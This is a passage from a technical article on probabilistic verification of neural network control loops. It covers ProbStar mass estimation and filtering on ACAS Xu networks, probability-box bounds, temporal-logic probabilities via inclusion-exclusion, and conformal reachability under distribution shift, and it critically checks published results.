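For polytopes far out in the tail of the distribution, a few rare draws can dominate the average. Zdravko Botev's minimax tilting (2017) shifts the distribution of each draw towards the part of the polytope that holds most of the probability, and multiplies the draw's contribution by a factor that corrects for the shift. It chooses the shift that minimizes the largest possible contribution of any draw. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this maximum is an upper bound on the polytope's probability mass. Without a shift, the largest contribution in the triangle example is 0.136 × 0.136 = 0.018. Tran's slides write the truncated Gaussian in the form that Botev's method takes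 as input.

An "exact" ProbStar analysis therefore computes the polytopes by exact splitting, apart from rounding in the linear programs, but estimates each polytope's probability mass numerically. The final probability can be a sum of tens of thousands of these estimates. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a probabilistic verifier sound if its proofs are always valid, and probably sound if they are valid with a chosen probability. ProbStar results would be probably sound if the tool combined the estimation errors into a confidence interval for the total. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues count probability stars among the methods with guaranteed bounds, which is correct only if the masses also have guaranteed bounds.

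We can measure the error in one published case, ACAS Xu network 1-7 with property 3. All 500 output sets are unsafe, so the violation probability equals the probability mass of the input set, 0.986574. Goubault and Putot, using a different method, also found that the entire input set violates the property. Exact analysis in the 2025 StarV paper gives the correct value, but the paper's approximate mode gives an interval from 0.984972 to 0.985307, whose upper end is 0.0013 too low. In the 2023 ProbStar results that Goubault and Putot quote, the exact mode has a larger error. It gives 0.976871, which is almost 0.01 too low.

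Such errors hardly matter when the result is close to 1 and the requirement has plainly failed, but they would matter a great deal if someone subtracted the result from 1 to get a small probability.

Boetius and colleagues note that computing these probabilities is #P-hard even for uniformly distributed inputs, so no method can avoid hard instances. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is generally harder than finding one.

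### Filtering out unlikely pieces

A network can split its input set into hundreds of thousands of pieces, most of which have almost no probability. StarV's approximate mode computes the probability of each intermediate ProbStar and drops those below the filtering threshold p_f.

Suppose the surviving pieces have a total unsafe mass of p, and the dropped pieces have a total mass of q. The dropped pieces could all have been safe or all unsafe, so the true probability lies between p and p + q. This interval holds for any threshold, provided the masses are accurate. Filtering adds computation, because the tool has to estimate masses at intermediate layers as well as at the output.

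Pieces that each fall below the threshold can together hold a lot of probability. On a rocket-landing network with nine inputs, Li and colleagues ran ProbStar with a threshold of 10⁻³ and got an interval 0.83 wide, which is almost uninformative. For the same network and property, Goubault and Putot quote an interval from 0 to 0.105 for a threshold of 10⁻⁵. The exact mode took more than three and a half hours and found an unsafe probability of zero.

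### ACAS Xu network 1-6

Property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark concerns a distant intruder, and a network violates it if "clear of conflict" gets a higher score than each of the other four advisories. Tran and colleagues analysed network 1-6 on 16 processor cores, with these results:

| | Exact | p_f = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Output sets | 376,352 | 4,874 |
| Output sets that touch the unsafe region | 80,621 | 2,662 |
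| Lower limit on the violation probability | 0.00000907 | 0.00000388 |
| Upper limit, inside the analysed set | 0.00000907 | 0.0538 |
| Upper limit, whole Gaussian | 0.0134 | 0.0673 |
| Time | 1,287 s | 228 s |

Filtering made the analysis nearly six times faster. The dropped pieces had a total probability of about 0.0538, and each was below the threshold of 10⁻⁵, so there were at least 5,383 of them. The resulting upper limit on the violation probability is almost 6,000 times the exact value. Filtering at this threshold works well for checking, for example, whether the violation probability is below 10%, but it can't show that a violation is as rare as one in 100,000.

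The limits for the whole Gaussian add the starts that nobody analysed. The five inputs have an input-set mass of 0.986574, so the mass outside is 1 − 0.986574 = 0.013426. Adding the exact violation probability gives

0.013426 + 0.000009 = 0.013435.

Nearly all of this limit comes from the cut-off. If inputs outside the ranges are possible, the exact analysis shows only that the violation probability is between 0.000009 and 0.0134, and running it longer won't narrow that interval. A wider input set would narrow it, but would also include encounters that the original property doesn't cover. If the ranges are true physical limits, the violation probability is 0.00000907/0.986574 = 0.0000092.

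Tran and colleagues drew 10 million samples for the same network, which should have been enough to confirm the exact value of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶. They report a violation probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to four violations, but we would expect about 91 at the exact value. The probability of seeing four or fewer would then be around 10⁻³³, so chance does not explain the difference.

The cut-off doesn't explain the mismatch either. For network 1-7, the sampled probability is 1 and ProbStar's is 0.986574, which suggests that the samples came only from inside the input set. That would raise the expected number of violations only from 91 to 92. The masses could be wrong, since the 80,621 unsafe pieces have an average mass of only about 10⁻¹⁰. But the lower limit from the filtered run still corresponds to 39 expected violations, so an error in the exact run alone can't explain the mismatch. The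 samples may have come from another distribution, or the table may contain a misprint. Tran and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch.

Earlier results for this network do not settle the question. Goubault and Putot quote an exact ProbStar value of 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ from 2023, about twice the 2025 value. Li and colleagues ran ProbStar on the network with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ and reported an upper limit of 0.997192 on the probability of safety. This implies that the probability of a violation is at least 0.0028, which is 300 times the exact value from 2025. They probably misplaced the decimal point by three digits, because the 2023 lower limit on the probability of a violation was 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ at the same threshold, and their limits for other networks agree with the 2023 values.

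For networks that violate the property more often, independent methods support the ProbStar values. On network 3-1, for example, the exact value from 2023 is 0.0445. Li and colleagues' boxes bound the violation probability between 0.028 and 0.077, and Goubault and Putot's method bounds it between 0.017 and 0.088. Neither method is precise enough to check a value near 10⁻⁵, since their upper bounds for network 1-6 are 0.015 and 0.020.

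An exact probability also takes much longer to compute than a yes/no answer. The verifier nnenum found a violation for network 1-6 in 1.6 seconds because it could stop at the first one. The extra time is easiest to justify for very rare violations. For network 5-3, the exact violation probability from ProbStar (2023) is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, so sampling would need about 550 million runs on average to find one violation.

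### When the distribution itself is uncertain

A ProbStar requires one fully specified Gaussian, but an engineer may know only that a sensor's standard deviation lies between 0.4 and 0.5. In the one-neuron loop with starts in [−1, 1], the probability that x(1) ≥ 0.5 is 0.099 if the standard deviation is 0.4 and 0.136 if it is 0.5, and values in between give probabilities in between. With a real network, repeating the ProbStar analysis for several standard deviations would not guarantee anything about the values not tried.

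Goubault and Putot instead start from a probability box, or p-box. It consists of a lower and an upper limit on Pr(X ≤ x) for every x, and stands for all distributions between them, Gaussian or not. They approximate it by a Dempster-Shafer structure, which is a list of intervals with weights that add up to 1. Each weight is an amount of probability that lies somewhere in its interval, with no claim about where. One of their examples has these intervals and weights:

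| Interval | Weight |
|---|---|
| [−1, 0.25] | 0.1 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.2 |
| [0.25, 1] | 0.3 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.1 |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.1 |
| [1, 2] | 0.2 |

To bound the probability that X ≤ 0.4, we add the weights of the intervals that lie entirely below 0.4, which gives a lower bound of 0.1. Then we add the weights of all intervals that contain any number up to 0.4, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. These bounds hold for every distribution that fits the structure.

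The method forms a box from every combination of one interval per input. The weight of each box is the product of its interval weights, which assumes that the inputs are independent. The method turns each box into a zonotope and passes it through the network with over-approximated ReLUs. The box's weight is added to both the lower and upper limits on the probability of an unsafe output if the output zonotope lies entirely in the unsafe region, and only to the upper limit if the zonotope partly overlaps it. The variables added by over-approximation cause no problem here, because the method only checks whether a zonotope is inside the region or touches it.

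Finer intervals give tighter limits. In a small example with two Gaussian inputs, the limits on the probability that one output is at least 2 were 0 and 0.1 with 10 intervals, 0.06 and 0.07 with 100, and 0.066 and 0.067 with 1,000. But the number of boxes is the product of the number of intervals for each input. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 boxes.

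Their analysis of network 1-6 took 46 seconds, compared with 207 seconds for ProbStar with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ in the 2023 results. Its upper limit was tighter, at 0.020 instead of 0.053, but its lower limit was 0. Both limits are guaranteed because computing them doesn't require estimating polytope masses. This makes the method the better choice when the distribution is uncertain or when a violation probability of a few percent is already informative. For very small probabilities under a known Gaussian, exact ProbStar analysis gives much finer resolution, subject to the numerical doubts above.

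Both methods make the strong assumption of independence in these tests, although a ProbStar can represent correlated Gaussian inputs through Σ. Suppose two sensor errors each exceed their limit with probability 0.05. The probability that both do so at once is 0.0025 if the errors are independent, but could be anything from 0 to 0.05 if their dependence is unknown.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues extend the Dempster-Shafer approach to partly known dependence. They use copulas, functions that combine the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution, and allow the copula to be any function between two limits. The weights of the intervals can also be uncertain. Their method carries both kinds of uncertainty through each layer and yields limits that hold for every compatible distribution. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the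 number of intervals grows exponentially with each affine step. They had not implemented the method when they published the theory in June 2026, so there are no ACAS Xu results to compare.

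## Computing the probability that a temporal formula holds

The α values that satisfy a temporal formula usually form several polytopes, which can overlap. ProbStarTL turns the formula into a union of ProbStars and computes the mass of the union, which counts overlaps once. In the examples below, the one-neuron loop starts from a standard normal α cut to [−1, 1], so the input set has a mass of 0.683. The loop's states are x(0) = α, x(1) = −α and x(2) = α.

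### From a formula to a union of ProbStars

In a reachable-set trace R, the set at step k has centre cₖ and basis Vₖ. Tran writes C(R, k, φ) for the part of the trace on which φ is true at step k. As in the yes/no check on α, an inequality becomes a linear constraint, "and" and "always" take intersections, and "or" and "eventually" take unions. At step k, an operator with the interval [a,b] combines the sets C(R, j, φ) for j from k+a to k+b.

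The slides write the rule for an inequality as the intersection of the reachable set with a half-space, which looks like a region of states. Intersecting these regions across time steps can give wrong answers. For □[0,1] (x ≥ −0.5), the permitted states are [−0.5, 1] at both steps, so intersecting the regions gives [−0.5, 1]. But step 0 requires α ≥ −0.5 and step 1 requires α ≤ 0.5, so the correct set of α values is [−0.5, 0.5].

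The slides also number the steps of "always" from a to b instead of from k+a to k+b. Under that definition, the inner □[0,5] of the cruise-control formula ◇[0,T] (u ∧ □[0,5] u) would cover steps 0 to 5 at whichever step the outer operator evaluates it, and the probability would not depend on T. The probabilities on the slides vary with T, so the tool presumably shifts the interval by k.

Tran and colleagues convert the formula in two stages. StarV first rewrites it in abstract disjunctive normal form, a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause consists of inequalities at particular steps joined by "and". This stage needs no information about the plant or the network. StarV then realises the clauses on a trace to obtain the computable disjunctive normal form, where every clause is a set of linear constraints on α.

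As an example, require that whenever x is above 0.5 at step 0 or 1, it is back at or below 0.5 one step later:

□[0,1] (x ≤ 0.5 ∨ ○(x ≤ 0.5)).

Write aₖ for x(k) ≤ 0.5. The formula becomes (a₀ ∨ a₁) ∧ (a₁ ∨ a₂), and multiplying out the brackets gives four clauses:

(a₀ ∧ a₁) ∨ (a₀ ∧ a₂) ∨ a₁ ∨ (a₁ ∧ a₂).

On the loop's trace, a₀ and a₂ both mean α ≤ 0.5, and a₁ means α ≥ −0.5. The clauses therefore become these intervals:

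| Clause | Values of α | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ ∧ a₁ | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.383 |
| a₀ ∧ a₂ | [−1, 0.5] | 0.533 |
| a₁ | [−0.5, 1] | 0.533 |
| a₁ ∧ a₂ | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.383 |

Each row is a ProbStar, because it adds linear constraints to those of the trace and leaves the Gaussian unchanged. An engineer can plot the whole trajectories that satisfy the clause by inserting the row's α values into cₖ + Vₖα for every k.

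In the second stage, replacing > by ≥ normally changes nothing because the boundary has probability zero, but it can give the wrong probability when a ReLU makes a quantity exactly zero over a whole region of α. Suppose the formula is y > 0, where y = ReLU(α) is zero for half of the distribution. On that half, the row pᵀVₖ is zero, so the constraint does not involve α. The relaxed version, y ≥ 0, is true there, so the computed mass is 0.683 when it should be 0.341. A verifier can avoid this error by checking the original strict inequality whenever pᵀVₖ = 0.

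### Dependence between time steps

An "always" formula needs only one clause if its subformula is an inequality. For □[0,1] (x ≥ −0.5), the clause is −0.5 ≤ α ≤ 0.5, which has probability mass 0.383. Dividing by the input set's mass gives 0.383/0.683 = 0.561, the probability that the formula holds given that the start lies in [−1, 1].

The probabilities at the separate steps are not enough to compute the probability that a formula holds across them. Given a start in the set, x ≥ −0.5 has probability 0.780 at step 0 and the same at step 1. Multiplying them gives 0.609, which is too high because the two steps are not independent. Starts below −0.5 fail at step 0, and starts above 0.5 fail at step 1. No start fails at both, so the probability of failing at either step is the sum of the two failure probabilities.

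A system that never moved would have the same probability of 0.780 at each step, but it would also satisfy the formula with probability 0.780, because a starting state that satisfies x ≥ −0.5 would satisfy it at every step. The per-step probabilities are therefore compatible with any answer from 0.561 to 0.780. The error from assuming independence grows over longer runs. The loop alternates between α and −α, so the probability that x ≥ −0.5 holds at ten consecutive steps is still 0.561, whereas multiplying ten factors of 0.780 gives 0.084.

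Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025) work in continuous time and estimate the probability of an STL formula from the distributions of the times at which events first occur (*Estimating event probabilities via signal temporal logic and first occurrence distributions*). A ProbStar trace doesn't need these distributions as input, because α determines the state at every step.

### Inclusion-exclusion

The masses in the table above add up to 1.83, because the clauses overlap. Tran corrects for this by inclusion-exclusion. For n ProbStars S₁ to Sₙ, the probability of their union is

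Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − … + (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ P(S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ),

where each sum counts every selection of different sets once. (The slides write i ≠ j under the second sum, which would count each pair twice if taken as ordered pairs.) Suppose some α lies in exactly m of the sets. The first sum counts it m times, the second subtracts it once for each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs, and so on. The total is 1 − (1 − 1)ᵐ = 1, so the formula counts every α in the union once.

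An intersection of polytopes is again a polytope, so each term is the mass of one ProbStar. There is one term for every non-empty selection of sets, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The four clauses of the example need 15 terms:

1.83146 − 2.29755 + 1.53170 − 0.38292 = 0.68269.

The result equals the input-set mass, so the formula holds for every analysed start, apart from a possible set of probability zero.

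Any trajectory that satisfies a₀ ∧ a₁ or a₁ ∧ a₂ also satisfies a₁, so both of these clauses are redundant. Removing them, a simplification called absorption, leaves a₁ ∨ (a₀ ∧ a₂) and reduces the calculation to three terms: 0.533 + 0.533 − 0.383 = 0.683.

Inclusion-exclusion can also become numerically unreliable when many clauses overlap. It adds and subtracts terms whose combined size can be far larger than the answer, and software only estimates each term. Suppose 21 clauses cover almost the same α values and every estimated mass has an independent relative error of about 0.01%. The formula has about two million terms, and their errors combine to about 14% of the answer. With 31 clauses, the combined error is more than four times the answer. The algorithm would be exact if the masses were exact, but with estimated masses its output is reliable only if few clauses overlap or the estimates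 are extremely accurate.

### Lower and upper bounds

Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate algorithm that computes only lower and upper bounds on the probability. Tran's lower bound is the largest probability mass of any single clause, since the union contains that clause. One upper bound is the sum of the clause masses, or the input-set mass if that is smaller. The slides give no upper bound, and the StarV paper does not specify which one the tool uses.

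These two bounds require computing n masses instead of 2ⁿ − 1. After absorption, the example has a lower bound of 0.533 and an upper bound of 0.683. The lower bound is loose when the clauses cover different α values, and the upper bound is loose when they cover the same ones. Since the sum is at most n times the largest mass, the upper bound is at most n times the lower bound. With 31 clauses, for example, the bounds could be 0.01 and 0.31.

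A better upper bound subtracts the overlap between neighbouring clauses:

P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) ≤ Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sᵢ₊₁).

The bound is valid because an α in m clauses lies in at most m − 1 of the overlaps between neighbouring clauses, so the right-hand side counts it at least once. Computing the bound requires 2n − 1 probability masses.

The bound suits the cruise-control formula, whose clause i requires the distance to be unsafe at the six steps from i to i+5. Two neighbouring clauses both hold when the distance is unsafe at all seven steps they cover. If the distance stays unsafe for nine steps, for example, the trajectory satisfies four clauses and lies in three overlaps between neighbouring clauses, so the bound counts it once. The bound therefore equals the expected number of separate unsafe episodes that last at least six steps, and it equals the exact probability if no trajectory has two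 such episodes. For T = 30, it requires computing 61 probability masses, compared with about 2.1 billion for inclusion-exclusion.

### Exact alternatives without overlaps

We can often avoid overlaps by rewriting the formula. "Eventually a" over steps 0 to 2 is a₀ ∨ a₁ ∨ a₂. If we sort trajectories by the first step at which a is true, we get

a₀ ∨ (¬a₀ ∧ a₁) ∨ (¬a₀ ∧ ¬a₁ ∧ a₂).

No trajectory satisfies two of these clauses, so their masses simply add up, and so do the estimation errors, without the amplification described above.

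The same idea works for "until". The braking requirement is that the distance must stay at least 10 metres until the car stops, at some step from 30 to 75. This gives 46 overlapping alternatives, one for each step, so inclusion-exclusion would need about 70 trillion terms. Clause j can instead require that the car is stopped at step j, that it was moving at every earlier step from 30 onwards, and that the distance was at least 10 metres at every step before j. These 46 clauses don't overlap, and each is a single polytope on a given trace. They cover every satisfying trajectory, because if the distance condition holds up to a later stopped step, it also holds up to the first one.

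Negation provides another shortcut. Every analysed α satisfies either φ or ¬φ, so

P(φ) = input-set mass − P(¬φ).

For ◇[0,T] (x ≥ 0), the negation is □[0,T] (x < 0), which is one polytope for any T. Subtracting the negation's probability from the total is risky when φ is very unlikely, because the two estimates are nearly equal and their difference can be mostly error. Adding up the small masses directly is safer in that case.

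For deeply nested formulas, a verifier can split the set of α at every inequality in the formula, at every step. Within a piece, each inequality has the same truth value for all α, so the verifier can evaluate the formula as it would on one trajectory. It then adds up the probabilities of the pieces on which the formula is true. In the response example, the cuts are at −0.5 and 0.5, and all three pieces satisfy the formula.

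The number of pieces depends on the number of random variables. With m inequalities and d variables, there are at most

1 + m + C(m,2) + … + C(m,d)

pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m inequalities. The cruise-control formula with T = 30 tests one inequality at 36 steps. With two random variables, one trace has at most 667 pieces, and with six it has at most 2.4 million. If fresh noise enters at each step, however, d can be as large as m, and the limit rises to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

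### Adding up separate traces

ReLU splits assign each α to only one trace, so the total probability is the sum of the probabilities for each trace. Inclusion-exclusion is needed only for the clauses within a trace.

Suppose the starts of the one-neuron loop range from −1.5 to 1, with α still standard normal, and the formula is ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0.75). The neuron is active on the trace with α ≥ −1. The formula holds there if α ≥ 0.75 or α ≤ −0.75, and these two clauses each have mass 0.068. On the other trace, x(1) = α + 2, so the formula holds if α lies between −1.25 and −1, which has mass 0.053. The total is

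0.068 + 0.068 + 0.053 = 0.189.

The input-set mass is now 0.775, so the probability given a start in the set is 0.244.

Keeping the traces separate greatly reduces the number of terms to compute. With 100 traces of ten clauses each, inclusion-exclusion needs 100 × 1,023 = 102,300 terms. Pooling all 1,000 clauses would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, nearly all of them intersections across traces that have no α in common. Keeping the traces separate also improves the lower bound. In the example, the bound rises from 0.068, the mass of the largest clause overall, to 0.121, the sum of the masses of the largest clause in each of the two traces.

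The upper bound must also include the mass of any pieces that the tool filtered out during reachability analysis.

### Raw and conditional probability

The requirement ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) holds for every start in [−1, 1]. Its two clauses, α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0, together cover this interval, which has probability 0.683. The remaining 0.317 is the probability of starting outside the interval, which the analysis did not cover.

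The raw probability is the mass that the untruncated Gaussian assigns to the initial states in the input set that satisfy the formula. Dividing it by the mass of the whole input set gives the conditional probability, which is 1 here. If the system can also start outside the input set, the raw probability is a lower bound on the probability under the full Gaussian, and adding the mass outside the set gives an upper bound.

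| | □[0,1] (x ≥ −0.5) | ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.383 | 0.683 |
| Conditional probability | 0.561 | 1 |
| Range for the whole Gaussian | 0.383 to 0.700 | 0.683 to 1 |
| True value for the whole Gaussian | 0.383 | 0.977 |

The last row follows from the loop's equations. Every start outside [−1, 1] violates the first formula. For the second formula, starts above 1 satisfy the inequality immediately, and starts between −2 and −1 satisfy it one step later. The conditional probability is not an estimate of the probability for the whole Gaussian, and for the first formula it is much higher.

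Confusing the two probabilities can reverse a verdict. Suppose a requirement must hold with probability 0.99, and the starting state has five independent variables, each cut off at three standard deviations. The input set then has mass 0.9866, so the raw probability cannot reach 0.99 even if every analysed trajectory satisfies the formula. Subtracting the raw probability of a violation from 1 causes the opposite error. For □[0,1] (x ≥ −0.5), the raw violation probability is 0.300, and the resulting 0.700 counts every unexamined starting state as satisfying the formula.

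The published notation is unclear about whether a result is a conditional probability or a raw probability mass. Tran's slides label the cruise-control results P(ACC ⊨ φ | X₀), which looks like a conditional probability given the initial set, but they define the probability of a ProbStar as its raw mass. Readers can convert between the two if they know the mass of the input set. The StarV paper lists that mass beside its results for the aircraft networks, but not beside its temporal results.

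### How the cost grows with the formula

The number of clauses depends on how the operators are nested. "Always" over an inequality gives one clause for any horizon, and "eventually" over an inequality gives one per step. "Eventually always" also gives one clause per step of the outer window, each with more inequalities. With "always eventually", the number of clauses multiplies at every step. The response formula □[0,T] (x ≤ 0.5 ∨ ○(x ≤ 0.5)) belongs to this last kind:

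| T | Clauses before absorption | Clauses after absorption | Clauses in the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 28 | 11 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,648 | 7,739 | 31 |

The negation, ◇[0,T] (x > 0.5 ∧ ○(x > 0.5)), describes two consecutive states that are both too high. It is much better to compute the negation's probability and subtract it from the probability mass of the input set. The difference in clause count is even larger for the cruise-control requirement that the distance becomes safe again within five steps. With T = 30, that requirement has 6³¹ (about 10²⁴) clauses before absorption, while its negation has 31.

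Realising the clauses on a trace can remove many more clauses. On the one-neuron loop, every even step imposes α ≤ 0.5 and every odd step imposes α ≥ −0.5. The 7,739 clauses for T = 30 therefore describe only three intervals, one of which lies inside the other two. A tool that simplified only after the abstract stage would never reach this step on long formulas, because it would first have to write out two billion clauses.

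Tran and colleagues timed ProbStarTL on a neural network cruise controller, using an eight-core desktop. Verification took 1.8 seconds for 10 time steps, 5.9 seconds for 20, 9.1 seconds for 30 and 29 seconds for 50, so five times as many steps took about 16 times as long. The work would have doubled with each step if the requirement had gained a clause at every step and the tool had computed every term of inclusion-exclusion. Either the requirement produced few clauses on these traces or the tool avoided most of the terms. The timings are therefore weak evidence of how long the tool would take on formulas that produce many overlapping clauses.

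StarV builds its traces for loops in which a feed-forward network with piecewise linear activations controls a discrete-time linear plant. Tran and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. The tool can also evaluate ProbStarTL on large linear systems that contain no network, and they say earlier tools checked only safety for these systems. Such a system has a single trace because it has no ReLU splits, so the computation needed to find the probability depends mostly on the number of clauses and random variables.

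## Nonlinear plants and systems known only through samples

Exact ProbStar analysis requires a linear plant, a controller with piecewise linear activations and a known Gaussian distribution for the starting state, and many control loops lack at least one of these. If a nonlinear plant's equations are known and its disturbances are bounded, over-approximation can still prove that a requirement holds for every starting state. NNV's documentation page *Neural Network Control Systems* lists plant types for linear, nonlinear and switched systems. For nonlinear equations, NNV calls CORA, which encloses the plant's motion using Taylor expansions and zonotopes, according to NNV's *Control Systems*.

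This approach fails if the noise is unbounded, or if the system is available only as a simulator whose code reachability tools cannot analyse. In these cases, one can instead compute a set or a verdict that holds with a stated probability.

### A surrogate learned from trajectories

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, assume only that an engineer can draw independent trajectories from the system. The starting states come from a chosen distribution on a bounded set. With n state variables and K steps after the start, each trajectory is a list of nK numbers to predict. The states within a trajectory depend on one another, but the trajectories are independent of each other, which is all the statistics require. The method has four steps:

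1. Sample training trajectories and train a ReLU network, the surrogate F, that maps a starting state to a predicted trajectory.
2. Write the set of starting states as a star set and compute the surrogate's reachable set, either exactly or by over-approximation. This set contains the prediction for every start.
3. Run the real system or simulator from new starts and record how far each trajectory is from its prediction.
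4. Choose an error margin from these records and enlarge the reachable set by it.

Long predictions are hard to learn, so in their tests Hashemi and colleagues trained a network to predict a single step and chained K copies of it. The chain is still a ReLU network, so star-set analysis applies.

The star sets account for the spread of starting states, and the error margin accounts for all of the surrogate's prediction errors, including those due to noise. The surrogate predicts only one trajectory per starting state, so even a perfectly trained surrogate of a noisy system needs a margin.

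### The conformal margin

For one component of the trajectory, such as the speed at step 20, the residual is the absolute difference between the true and predicted values. Suppose we have L held-out trajectories and want a margin that covers a new residual with probability at least δ. Conformal calibration uses

R* = the ℓ-th smallest held-out residual, where ℓ = ⌈(L + 1)δ⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. To see why this works, add the new residual to the L old ones. Since all come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any of the L + 1 ranks. It is therefore at most R* with probability at least ℓ/(L + 1), which is at least δ. This argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the surrogate. A bad surrogate only makes the margin larger.

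Suppose the one-neuron loop is available only as a noisy simulator, and the surrogate has learned x(1) = −α. In 19 held-out runs, the three largest errors at step 1 are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13. For δ = 0.9, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the margin is 0.10. The enlarged set is

x(1) = −α + 0.1β, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ β ≤ 1,

which ranges from −1.1 to 1.1. For δ = 0.95, the margin is the largest error, 0.13. For δ = 0.99, the rank would be 20, but there are only 19 residuals, so no finite margin has a guarantee. That level needs at least 99 runs.

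A trajectory stays in the enlarged set if all its components stay within their margins. Hashemi and colleagues calibrate each component separately and add up the failure probabilities. Their theorem states that the enlarged set contains a new trajectory with probability at least

1 − nK(1 − δ).

Because of this sum, high coverage requires many held-out runs. The paper's cruise-control test tracked six state variables over 50 steps, giving 300 components. To reach 99% overall, each component may fail with probability at most 0.01/300, which takes at least 29,999 held-out runs. The paper's own formula for the minimum gives about twice that number. The test used 40,000 runs. Training the surrogate took two hours, exact star analysis about ten seconds and calibration three seconds.

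The quadcopter test also used 40,000 runs, but it had 600 components, so the theorem requires at least 59,999 runs for 99%. Even when the largest residual is used as the margin for every component, 40,000 runs support only 1 − 600/40,001, or 98.5%. The reported 99% therefore doesn't follow from the theorem, although the shortfall is small.

### One score for the whole trajectory

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, avoid the sum by giving each trajectory a single score, its largest scaled error:

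R = the maximum over j of |xⱼ − Fⱼ| / sⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the true value of component j, Fⱼ is its prediction, and sⱼ is a positive scale that makes errors in metres comparable with errors in metres per second. If R* is the conformal quantile of these scores, the margin for component j is sⱼR*. All components stay within their margins exactly when R ≤ R*, so one quantile covers the whole trajectory. A 99% guarantee needs only 99 runs, however many variables and steps there are.

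For a quadcopter with 12 variables over 100 steps, the paper calculates that the older method would need 24 million runs for 99.99% coverage. The rank formula gives about 12 million. The new method needs 9,999, and the experiment used 20,000.

They also trained the surrogate to reduce a high quantile of the score instead of the mean squared error, because a surrogate with a small average error can still make a few large errors, and those determine the margin. They then adjusted the scales using a separate sample. Calibration has to come after both steps, on fresh runs. If the engineer tuned the surrogate or the scales on the calibration runs, the errors on those runs would tend to be smaller than on new trajectories, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

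### What is random in the guarantee

The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning its probability is over the draw of both the calibration runs and the new trajectory. A given set of calibration runs fixes the margin and therefore its true coverage, which remains unknown. Across possible calibration sets, this coverage follows a Beta(ℓ, L + 1 − ℓ) distribution if the scores have no ties.

With 19 runs and ℓ = 18, the coverage averages 0.9, but it is below 0.9 for about 42% of calibration sets and below 0.8 for 8%. An engineer with only one calibration set can't tell whether its coverage is this low. This is much less of a problem with larger sets, since with 10,000 runs the standard deviation of the coverage is at most 0.005.

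A two-level guarantee separates the two sources of randomness. For a chosen failure probability ε, it states that the coverage is above 1 − ε with confidence

1 − Pr(B ≤ 1 − ε), where B follows Beta(ℓ, L + 1 − ℓ).

The confidence is a probability over random draws of the calibration set, and the coverage is a probability over new trajectories. If the margin is the largest calibration score, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^L. A coverage of 0.999 with confidence 0.999 requires 6,905 calibration runs, compared with 999 for a marginal guarantee of 0.999.

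Neither kind of guarantee applies to every starting state. Suppose a controller crashes from every state in one corner of the starting set, and the sampling distribution gives that corner a probability of 0.5%. A 99% coverage statement can still be correct. Star sets include the surrogate's predictions from that corner, but those predictions may be wrong.

### When deployment differs from simulation

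The rank argument fails if the new trajectory comes from a different distribution than the calibration runs. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh therefore assume a bound τ on the difference between the two distributions. One measure they use is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. If this distance is at most τ, a set that covers 99.5% of simulated trajectories covers at least 99.5% − τ of real ones.

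To guarantee coverage 1 − ε after deployment, they calibrate at the higher level

(1 + 1/L)(1 − ε + τ).

The first factor is a small correction for the finite number of runs. The level must stay below 1, so the method gives no guarantee if τ is at least ε. For example, a 99% guarantee has ε = 0.01, so a shift of τ = 0.02 rules it out.

The tests simulated deployment by increasing the noise. They measured how many of 300,000 trajectories from the noisier system had a score within the margin, with and without the correction. Each test used 10,000 calibration runs.

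| System | Guaranteed coverage | Assumed bound τ | Coverage with correction | Coverage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 70% | 0.25 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

With ordinary calibration, coverage fell below the required level in all three tests, but the corrected version maintained it. Ordinary calibration was accurate when there was no shift, where a 95% margin for a two-variable system covered 95.05% of new trajectories.

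In both quadcopter tests, the enlarged reachable sets contained all 10,000 trajectories checked, even without the correction. This is better than the coverage in the table because a reachable set includes the predictions from all starts, so a trajectory far from its own prediction can still be close to another one. That doesn't help when a check pairs each start with its own prediction, as a check on the shared α does, so the coverage in the table is more relevant for temporal formulas.

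The weak point is τ. The tests used 300,000 trajectories of each system to estimate the shift. An engineer who could collect that many from the deployed system could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the correction. In practice, τ is usually an assumption, and the method is most useful for finding out how large the shift can be before a result no longer holds.

### Checking a formula on the enlarged sets

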